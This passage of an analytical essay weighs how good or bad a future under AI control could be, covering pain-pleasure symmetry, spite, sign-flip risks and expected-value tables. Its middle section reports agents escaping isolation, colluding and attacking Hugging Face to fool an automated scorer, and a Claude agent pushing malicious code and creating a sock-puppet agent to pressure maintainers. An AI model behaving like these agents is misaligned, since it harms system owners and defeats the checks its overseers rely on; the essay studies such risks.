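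The worst future would then also be easier to reach by accident. If each factor is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the probability that four factors all exceed 0.9 is one in 10,000, while for two it is one in 100. This would be a reason to think premise 3 is safer than premise 4. But nobody has counted the conditions for either outcome, and a hell may have some of its own, since its victims must stay alive and conscious and not become numb to what is happening to them.

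In the product model, a future can also be full of people without being extremely good or extremely bad. Values thin out gradually between zero and the top, with no cluster at the top. If the model is roughly right, many AIs with goals that refer to humans would bring about futures that are somewhat good or somewhat bad. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* discusses a view it calls Dichotomy, according to which the future is almost certain to have either close to zero value or one particular, very high value. Someone who accepts the structural claim might add a very low value as a third possibility, but that would still leave out these intermediate futures.

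### Whether the worst needs an aim

The case for premise 4 mirrors the case for premise 3. Forethought notes that the worst experiences, like the best, seem to be far more extreme than most others. If so, most ways of causing suffering cause much less of it than the most effective way. An agent that causes suffering only as a by-product has no reason to look for the most effective way and will probably miss it, just as an agent with no interest in happiness will probably miss the best future.

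Competition might produce the worst outcomes without anyone aiming for them. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics* argues that overwhelming pain evolved because it helped animals survive, and that a competitive future could favour it again, perhaps even at the highest possible intensity in minds designed to be as motivated as possible. Suppose several AIs are competing for territory, and the workers that feel the worst pain when they fail also work hardest. The AIs that build such workers win and copy the design, so suffering spreads even though none of the AIs pursues it for its own sake.

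This suffering would have limits. A worker in constant agony may not be able to work, so competition would favour pain that comes with failure and stops when the worker does better. The AIs would also build only as many workers as they needed. An agent that wanted suffering would instead keep the pain constant and use all its resources to create more victims. The argument also assumes that pain motivates better than anything else, and engineers might find a better method.

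Premise 4 is therefore plausible for the worst outcomes, measured by total suffering. It is much less secure for the most intense suffering a single mind could feel, because competition could conceivably produce that in some minds without malice.

### Whether the best needs humans

Some utilitarians argue that an asteroid wiping out all complex life is very different from an AI killing everyone and then spreading through the galaxies. The death of everyone now alive would be terrible in both cases. But after the asteroid, no one is left to enjoy anything and the future is worth zero, while the AI's universe may still contain intelligent beings with lives of their own. If happiness counts equally in any kind of mind, a civilization of happy AIs could be worth as much as one of happy people, and anyone who denies this has to explain what is so special about being human.

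Forethought does not rule out this view. It gives extinction a value of zero only if people leave no morally valuable successor, and it accepts that a society run by AI systems could in principle reach a nearly perfect future.

Digital minds might even be able to do better than people. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) give several reasons in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, assuming that suitably designed AI could be conscious.

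- Digital minds could be copied as soon as there was hardware to run them.
- They might need far less energy. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as many months of life.
- They could probably think thousands of times as fast as people do, and so fit thousands of years of experience into one year.
- Their pleasures could last. People enjoy food only while they are hungry, and boredom spoils most other pleasures, but a designer could leave these limits out.

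The opposing view is that an AI civilization would probably lack whatever makes a future good. The AIs might not be conscious, or they might be conscious but have no interest in happiness, friendship or anything else people would recognize as worthwhile. In a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said that AIs in control might care about things alien to us that perhaps have "no moral value at all". In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) still counts both extinction and takeover by misaligned AI as futures worth roughly zero.

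Defenders of AI civilizations reply that nobody knows what AIs would value, so their future could be better than ours as easily as worse. This reply is weak if the target is as small as Forethought thinks. An AI whose goals nobody chose would probably miss it, much as someone throwing a dart blindfolded would probably miss the bullseye.

A small target is hard for people to hit too. Two people who both want to maximize happiness may still disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. Forethought therefore doubts the common belief that humans would come to agree with each other after enough reflection, but not with AIs or aliens. If nothing draws minds towards the same values, the preferences humans share are too vague to lead everyone to the same small target. If something does, such as good arguments or the experience of happiness itself,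 it may draw AIs there as well.

People are certainly conscious and care about how their own lives feel, so a future they control would probably contain some happiness. Nobody can yet say the same of a future controlled by an AI. This is a good reason to expect more from a future that people control, but it doesn't show that the best future has to contain people.

These arguments affect how the structural claim should be worded. An AI that wants as much bliss as possible in any mind has a goal that refers to humans by the earlier test, because making people happier raises its score. But it would probably replace people with minds that need fewer resources. An AI that wants only to maximize its own pleasure, and makes countless copies of itself to do so, doesn't have a goal that refers to humans. If it can feel pleasure, its future could still be enormously good by a utilitarian's standards,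 or enormously bad if the sign of its goal were reversed.

The claim is therefore more accurate if it is about goals that refer to minds that can be well or badly off, whether or not those minds resemble ours. It then no longer implies that the best and worst futures contain humans. It also groups the self-pleasing AI with an AI that loves people, though the self-pleasing AI would treat people just as a paperclip maximizer does. Someone who wants to know what will happen to humanity still needs the narrower claim about goals that refer to humans.

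Even the broader version assumes that a good life requires experience. Some philosophers think a life goes well to the extent that whoever lives it gets what they want. Shulman and Bostrom point out that, on this theory, designers could make minds that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as one that wants there to be at least fourteen stars. A paperclip maximizer surrounded by paperclips might then be doing very well, whether or not it is conscious. Many who hold the theory avoid this result by excluding unreasonable desires, such as an obsession with counting blades of grass. They would presumably exclude the desire for endless paperclips too.

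### Whether the extremes are equally far from zero

In the signed model, the best and worst experiences are worth +1 and −1. Whether that is realistic depends partly on how much pleasure and how much pain an AI could produce with the same resources.

Carl Shulman took up this question in a 2012 blog post, *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* According to the EA Forum's *Hedonium* entry, he introduced the word "hedonium" for resources arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, and "dolorium" for those arranged to produce as much pain. Let $H$ be the units of pleasure that hedonium produces per joule, and $D$ the units of pain that dolorium produces per joule. An AI with $E$ joules can then produce a net total anywhere from $+EH$ to $-ED$. By default, Shulman expects that $H = D$, which would put the extremes equally far from zero.

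One objection is that the worst pains people know seem stronger than the best pleasures. Shulman attributes this to evolution, and Shulman and Bostrom explain it in more detail. An animal that stays in a fire for a few moments may lose all its future chances to reproduce. A single meal matters far less because starving takes weeks, and a minute of mating produces few offspring on average. Evolution therefore favored unbearable pain from burns more strongly than ecstasy from meals. A designer would not have this constraint and could build minds whose pleasures are as intense as the worst pains.

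Knutsson (2017) replies that it is unclear what $H$ and $D$ measure. Comparing them, he says, is like asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient, which nobody could answer without knowing what counts as one unit of each. One proposal is to use the smallest noticeable difference in pleasure or pain as the unit. But an AI that maximized the number of these units might build a mind that noticed a vast number of tiny differences without ever experiencing the severe suffering that people fear.

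Knutsson also distinguishes efficiency from intensity. A hundred minds that each have one unit of pleasure contain as much pleasure in total as one mind with a hundred units, so hedonium might consist of many mildly contented minds. $H$ could therefore equal $D$ even if the worst possible pain were much more intense than the greatest possible pleasure. Shulman's comparison also leaves out the work of inventing and building the hardware. If dolorium were easier to design, an AI could start producing it sooner or with fewer resources, even if both ran equally efficiently once built.

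Shulman writes that the symmetry seems to hold, judging by data such as the choices agents make. Knutsson asks him to explain how such data support it, and the Center for Reducing Suffering objects that his post doesn't justify assuming symmetry. The choices of people and animals come from evolved brains, so we can't infer from them what optimized hardware would do, particularly if evolution has distorted the balance between pleasure and pain in the way Shulman describes.

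The Center for Reducing Suffering also questions whether pleasure has an upper extreme. On some Epicurean views, the best possible state is the complete absence of pain and disturbance. Hedonium could then be no better than a peaceful mind, and if peace is worth no more than not existing, there would be no positive happiness to offset suffering. Most people who report intense bliss would disagree, although one meditator who has experienced many such states also denies that pleasure is a positive good. The Center adds that people may be as far from having felt the worst possible suffering as from the greatest possible pleasure, so our limited experience is no reason to assume that the two are equal.

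Shulman's evolutionary argument removes the main reason for expecting $D$ to be larger than $H$ in designed minds, which is that pain is stronger than pleasure in ours. But it doesn't show that $D$ and $H$ are equal. Without an agreed unit, $H = D$ is a starting assumption for calculations, and someone can choose a different one without being wrong about the evidence. If $D$ were three times $H$, the lowest value in the signed model would fall from −0.66 to about −2, while the highest would stay the same.

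Even if everyone agreed on $H$ and $D$, ethical theories would weigh the two extremes differently. In an example from Forethought, the best feasible future is worth 1. The worst is worth −1 on one utilitarian view and −10,000 on another, because the second view limits how good a future can be but not how bad.

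## How probable the two extremes are

If the worst future is 10,000 times as bad as the best is good, it outweighs the best unless it is at least 10,000 times less likely. People choosing between kinds of AI therefore need probabilities as well as values. Nobody can measure these probabilities, because nobody has built a superintelligence, and most people who publish estimates call them guesses.

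### Two small targets

The simplest way to argue that both extremes are improbable is to count possible goals. An AI could aim to make paperclips, find prime numbers or arrange molecules in a certain way, and very few possible goals involve people. Only a fraction of those describe good lives well enough to produce the best future or single out the worst lives. Yudkowsky reasons similarly when he calls fates worse than death a much smaller target than extinction.

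Kolmogorov complexity can make the argument look overwhelming. Suppose it takes 200 more bits to describe a goal about human-like minds than a goal about paperclips. Since every extra bit halves a goal's weight, the goal about minds has

$$2^{-200} \approx 6 \times 10^{-61}$$

times the weight of the paperclip goal. Nick Bostrom has estimated that the future could contain $10^{58}$ centuries of simulated human life, or $10^{60}$ years. If we multiply even that many years by this weight, we get about seven months. Someone who trusted the calculation could ignore digital heavens and hells alike.

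Sotala and Gloor argue that suffering risks are comparable to extinction risks in both severity and probability. This conflicts with Yudkowsky's view less than it seems to. Sotala and Gloor include suffering that an AI causes as a by-product, which could happen under a wide range of goals, while Yudkowsky is thinking mainly of an AI that specifically wants or identifies terrible outcomes. Such an AI could be improbable even if incidental suffering is likely.

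The counting argument relies on an ignorance prior, which spreads probability evenly over the possibilities when no evidence favours any of them. The result depends on how one divides the possibilities. If the only two are "mentions humans" and "doesn't mention humans", each gets one half. If there is one possibility for each noun in a large dictionary, goals about humans might get one in a thousand. Weighting goals by description length can give those about humans a probability of $10^{-60}$. None of these figures reflects how people build AI.

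### Goals that come from training

Developers train AI on human-written text to do things people want, and often reward it according to human judgments. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) predicts that, other things being equal, such a system is more likely to learn goals that are more consistently correlated with reward.

Making paperclips has no connection to a chat assistant's reward. Helping people usually earns reward, except when raters misjudge an answer, while pleasing the raters earns it even then. If training favours goals that earn reward more reliably, it should favour pleasing the raters over helping people, and both over making paperclips.

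Coincidences in training can also affect what a model learns. If the best-rated answers all happened to be long, a model might come to value length. Training on a wider range of tasks would remove many such coincidences, but some might remain. A model is likely to learn those that explain its rewards simply.

Some evidence suggests that models also acquire preferences nobody meant to give them. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports that language models have strong and stable preferences about how to spend their time, and that many of these don't seem to come from deliberate choices by AI companies or from commercial incentives. For example, the models prefer abstract reflection to troubleshooting, although developers trained many of them heavily to write code.

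These preferences aren't random, since abstract reflection is a recognizably human pastime. But by the earlier test, a preference for abstract reflection doesn't refer to humans, because an AI could keep reflecting after everyone had died. Training on human data therefore makes goals with some connection to people far more likely than the ignorance prior implies, but it doesn't make goals that require people to exist equally likely.

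A connection to people doesn't make the good extreme more likely than the bad one, either. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI that absorbed concepts without bias would care about Heaven and Hell to about the same degree.

Suppose such an AI controls $10^{18}$ stars and uses a billionth of them, or a billion stars, for paradise and another billion for torment. If a star of torment is as bad as a star of paradise is good, the two cancel out. If torment is three times as bad, the total is −2 billion, and the AI would have to build three stars of paradise for every star of torment to bring the total to zero.

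Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect AIs to pick up preferences this way. They suspect that caring a little about everything we hear about is a human quirk, perhaps related to peer pressure and our tribal ancestry. Training that rewards kindness would also favour Heaven, provided it affects what the models want as well as what they do.

### What recent failures were aimed at

Actual failures are a better guide to AI goals than counting possible goals. The best-documented failure happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit flaws in software. Each agent had to use one particular flaw to extract a hidden piece of text, called a flag, from a program. Many of the tasks were impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing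 AI models and data.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from the AI evaluator METR and Redwood Research, read the agents' messages and reasoning for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that the agents weren't mainly looking for answers, since within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw, so they looked for ways to fool it and hoped to find information about it at Hugging Face. The scorer didn't read transcripts, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated.

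Wijk and colleagues had AI systems sort the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Each agent could have several motives. Ninety-seven wanted access to the scorer or information about it, 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents. Learning about the scorer was the main motive for about 60 percent. The researchers didn't have time to check the sorting in detail, but it agrees with what they read themselves.

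No category on the list involves hurting or helping people. The agents knew that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some wondered whether it was ethical, but these concerns very rarely stopped them. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher from a hacked system, which it considered manipulation. None tried to alert a human to what was happening.

The agents were much more considerate towards each other. Some ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the rest. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she hadn't expected this altruism, and that the agents pressed one another to make these sacrifices "in a very human way".

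In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on human ratings, described the same problem more generally. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), he and Geoffrey Hinton warned that this method rewards AI for getting high scores and doesn't teach it to help people. Christiano's example was a Claude agent that posted malicious code on the software site GitHub during a safety test. When the software's maintainers obstructed it, the agent created a second agent to pose as a user and argue that the code was reasonable.

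In both incidents, the agents treated people mainly as obstacles or as owners of something useful, as an indifferent optimizer would. But a software test offers few chances to be kind or cruel, so it could easily fail to reveal a goal that refers to people. The investigators of the July attack also didn't study whether the agents would have been willing to do more serious harm.

### Whether a goal about scores refers to people

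Suppose the score is a number in a computer. Changing everyone's lives without changing the number wouldn't affect the AI's success, so its goal doesn't refer to humans. Like Gloor's paperclip protector, the AI could reach its goal with very few resources and use the rest for research that might involve suffering minds.

If the goal is instead a high rating from a living person, it refers to humans and gives the AI a reason to keep some alive. But the AI only needs them to give the rating, and gains nothing if they are happy about it. It could get the rating from people it had drugged, frightened or bred to approve of everything. The result could be quite bad for them, but the AI would have no reason to make it as bad as possible or to keep more people than the rating required.

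If an AI's goal is approval from anything that counts as a rater, it can replace people with programs. Developers already use AI models to grade other models, so this would be a small change.

The agents in July thought they were dealing with an automated scorer. They often reasoned about getting past automated security checks and rarely about hiding from people. This best fits a goal that concerns a scoring program's result and doesn't refer to humans, although nobody knows whether the agents wanted high scores for their own sake. If future AIs generalize in the same way, losing control of them would most likely lead to an indifferent future, where incidental suffering would be the main risk of negative value.

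### Whether AIs could become spiteful

A spiteful AI would be a much more direct route to the worst extreme. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton define spite as a terminal, or final, preference for frustrating others' preferences, at least under some conditions. An AI that hurts someone only to make a threat believable isn't spiteful in this sense, because it would stop once the harm was no longer useful.

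Research on animals also distinguishes spite from punishment. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* describes an experiment in which chimpanzees were most likely to take away a partner's food if the partner had stolen from them, which looks like punishment. In another experiment, capuchin monkeys took food away from a partner who had more than they did, and were just as likely to do so no matter how the partner had got it, which looks like spite. Spite may evolve because it deters others from attacking.

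Competition could produce it in AI as well. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that training AI systems against each other could select for undesirable character traits. Suppose an agent can pay 1 point to take 3 points from a rival. If training rewards the agent for its own points, it loses by doing this. If training rewards its lead over the average of $n$ rivals, its lead changes by

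$$\frac{3}{n} - 1.$$

An agent that hurts a rival gains 2 if it has one rival, breaks even if it has three, and loses 0.7 if it has ten. Contests between two AIs are therefore much more likely to encourage hurting rivals than contests among many. Training wouldn't necessarily prevent an agent from enjoying the harm, because it would get the same reward as an agent that hurts its rivals only to win.

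AIs could also learn spite from people, since human writing is full of revenge. If an AI might pick up a trace of human kindness from its training, it might also pick up a trace of the pleasure people take in an enemy's suffering. Developers who try to teach an AI a sense of justice could end up teaching it that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. Experiments on emergent misalignment found that narrow training on bad advice can make a model behave like a villain.

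The main argument against AIs becoming spiteful is that most training gives them no reason to. An assistant gains nothing by frustrating the person rating it, and raters would mark down any malice they noticed. Animals competed for food and mates for hundreds of millions of years, while most of today's models are trained largely by answering questions and writing programs. If they learn to make threats, it will probably be as a means to an end. The agents in July lied and broke into computers, but the investigators described no motive like spite.

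Spite towards people now alive would also be limited in scale. Eight billion victims would be an unprecedented horror, but to come near the worst possible future, an AI would have to want new victims as well. Spite seems unlikely to arise by accident in an AI that people train mainly to be useful, but it is a more serious possibility in systems that companies or armies train to defeat opponents.

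People may be the more likely source of a wish to cause suffering. *David Althaus's Shortform* describes a pilot survey in which 22 percent of religious participants at least tentatively agreed that if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish sinners. Agreeing with a survey statement is very different from building a hell, but an AI that faithfully served someone who meant it could build one. Tomasik similarly notes, in his near-miss essay on Reducing Suffering, that many believers have for thousands of years regarded eternal torture as part of perfect justice.

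Tomasik still worries somewhat less about changes in human values than about near-miss AI. Human brains are alike, and basic instincts seem likely to prevent the worst changes, such as most people wanting as much suffering as physically possible. An AI with a flawed goal would have no such instincts.

### Estimates and what they are based on

Most published estimates concern the chance that AI takes control at all. Christiano told Patel in an interview (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that the risk of a takeover over the next year looks more like 10 percent than 1 percent, and would be significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that by takeover Christiano means AI systems "call the shots" and nobody can stop them. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die.

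The probability of a takeover followed by either extreme is the probability of a takeover multiplied by the chance that a takeover leads to that extreme. If, for example, a takeover has a probability of 10 percent and one takeover in a thousand leads to optimized suffering, the combined probability is one in 10,000. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and there is no comparable basis for estimating it.

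Nate Soares, who was then already at MIRI, tried in 2022 to forecast the whole range. His scale has seven classes:

- Strong utopia achieves at least 95 percent of the future's potential value.
- Weak utopia falls short of that but is still a glorious civilization.
- A "pretty good" future has lives about as good as that of a fairly happy person in 2022.
- A "conscious meh" future contains a lot of experience and is no worse than an empty universe.
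- An "unconscious meh" future contains little or no experience. The paperclip universe belongs here.
- Weak dystopia is worse than an empty universe.
- Strong dystopia is about as bad as physically possible.

Soares expected that AI built with anything like the techniques of the time would by default turn the reachable universe into a valueless wasteland. He didn't think people could reach the best futures without superintelligence either. He gave an 80 percent chance that aliens or their AI would eventually overpower us if humanity never built it. He called his probabilities very rough and off-the-cuff, and he gave them before companies had built the agents whose failures have since been documented.

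The two extreme classes are asymmetric. Strong dystopia includes only futures close to the worst physically possible, so a future half as bad would count as weak dystopia. A forecaster could therefore give strong dystopia almost no probability and still expect an enormous amount of suffering.

Others expect most of the probability to lie between the extremes. *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction* argues against the view that the future will be worth either almost nothing or almost as much as it could be. Its author expects AI to improve gradually and unevenly, people to adapt, and trade with AIs to be easier than many suppose, so that the future is a compromise among many parties, as the present is. If so, both extremes are less likely, because each requires one goal to determine what happens almost everywhere.

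The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo informally estimated the probability of a sign flip at about 1 in 30,000, give or take a factor of ten, and gave reasons for it. In the discussion *likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, he said he would probably have given 1 in 3,000 beforehand, but lowered this by a factor of ten when another participant argued that developers would notice and turn the system off. He didn't go lower because the bug had already happened once, in an important system at a major AI company, and he thought greater care in future would reduce the probability only by a factor of ten or so.

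The other participant gave a figure of under one in a million for a different event, that an AI trained from scratch on a reversed objective kills everyone before its developers notice the error. This figure assumes that the error has already occurred, and killing people requires much less than keeping them in torment. The participant would have gone lower but distrusted very small probabilities, because hardly anyone can make a million such statements and be wrong about only one.

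Neither figure comes from counting how often sign errors get through in powerful systems. Kokotajlo thought even a one-in-a-million chance was too high for something so terrible, especially since an extra hour or so of checking the code could have prevented OpenAI's bug. The other participant replied that raising the alarm might do more harm than good by making AI researchers think people who worry about AI risk are crazy.

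Althaus thinks a totalitarian or fanatical regime is very unlikely to control most of humanity's future, but that there is perhaps a more than 1 percent chance that one will control a substantial part of the universe and cause astronomical suffering indefinitely. One percent is 300 times Kokotajlo's figure for a sign flip. Both estimates are guesses, but the gap suggests that people who want to prevent deliberate suffering should worry more about who controls AI than about sign flips.

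### Whether alignment research raises the risk

Tomasik's curve of near-miss risk peaks somewhere between no alignment research and perfect research. A little more research raises the risk before the peak and lowers it after, and he doesn't claim to know which side humanity is on.

A toy model shows how the curve arises. Let $e$ be the quality of alignment research, from 0 to 1. Suppose the AI's goal refers to human values with probability $e$ and, if it does, is correct with probability $e$. The probability of success is then $e^2$, and the probability of a near miss is $e(1-e)$.

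| Quality of research | Indifferent AI | Near miss | Success | Average if a near miss is worth −100 | Average if a near miss is worth −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 9% | 1% | −8 | +0.1 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 21% | 9% | −12 | +6.9 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0 | +22.5 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 16% | 64% | +48 | +62.4 |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | +100 | +100 |

This example values success at +100 and an indifferent AI at 0. Near misses are most common at 0.5, but the average outcome starts to improve well before that. If a near miss is worth −100, further research improves the average from 0.25 onwards, because successes then increase faster than near misses. If a near miss is worth only −10, research helps from about 0.05. The decision to do more research should therefore depend on the peak of Tomasik's curve only if near misses are all that matters.

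Tomasik warns that the curve leaves out other sources of suffering and the benefits of success. He thinks people who worry about near misses can do more good by studying how to avoid them than by trying to increase or decrease alignment research in general.

His threshold of one in a million for a sign flip comes from supposing, for the sake of example, that the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering it could. If we call that share $d$ and the probability of a sign flip $p$, telling an AI to minimize suffering changes the expected share by

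$$-(1-p)d + p(1-d) = p - d.$$

The instruction does harm on average whenever $p$ is greater than $d$. Kokotajlo's guess for $p$, 1 in 30,000, is about 33 times Tomasik's guess for $d$, so together they imply that people shouldn't give an AI this instruction. If $d$ were one in a thousand, the same probability of a sign flip would be well below the level at which the instruction does harm on average.

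The calculation also assumes that the instruction works perfectly unless the sign flips, and that a flipped AI produces the maximum suffering. If the AI removed only half of the default suffering, the threshold would fall to about half of $d$. If a flipped AI produced only a thousandth of the maximum, the threshold would rise about a thousandfold.

The result changes even more for someone who wants to create happiness. Most futures contain almost none of the happiness they could, so there is little to lose if the AI minimizes it and much to gain if the AI maximizes it. For a goal that counts happiness and suffering equally, with success worth +1, a sign flip worth −1 and the default near 0, the threshold is one half. The extremely low threshold applies only to people who want to reduce something that is already far rarer than it could be.

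### Probability times value

The table below combines these possibilities for a goal that refers to humans. The probabilities and values are invented, with the best outcome set at +100 and extinction at 0.

| Outcome | Probability | Value | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the best | 5% | +100 | +5 |
| Modestly good lives for some people | 35% | +1 | +0.35 |
| No people, or lives worth about zero | 40% | 0 | 0 |
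| Incidental suffering from a flawed goal | 19.9% | −10 | −1.99 |
| Optimized suffering | 0.1% | $-W$ | $-0.001W$ |

The average is $3.36 - 0.001W$. For an indifferent goal, suppose a 90 percent chance of a future worth 0 and a 10 percent chance of incidental suffering worth −1. The average is then −0.1.

If the worst outcome is as far from zero as the best, $W$ is 100 and the goal that refers to humans has an average of +3.26. That average falls to zero when $W$ reaches 3,360, where the worst outcome is about 34 times as far from zero as the best. The indifferent goal becomes the better choice when $W$ passes 3,460. If indifferent AIs caused more suffering, with an average of −3, $W$ would have to pass 6,360 for the indifferent goal to be better.

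Kokotajlo's figure changes the break-even ratio considerably. If optimized suffering has a probability of 1 in 30,000 and the difference goes to outcomes worth zero, the average stays positive until $W$ reaches about 100,000, a ratio of 1 to 1,000. But on Forethought's more pessimistic utilitarian view, the ratio is 1 to 10,000, so $W$ is a million and the average is about −30. The average would then be positive only if optimized suffering were rarer than 1 in 300,000.

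The average is also sensitive to much more ordinary possibilities. If the chance of a future close to the best is 1 percent instead of 5, and the other 4 percent goes to outcomes worth zero, the average is −0.64 before we count any optimized suffering. The average is also negative if incidental suffering from a flawed goal is worth −30 instead of −10. In either case, people would do better on average with an indifferent AI whose future is worth −0.1, even if nobody made a sign error or built a spiteful machine.
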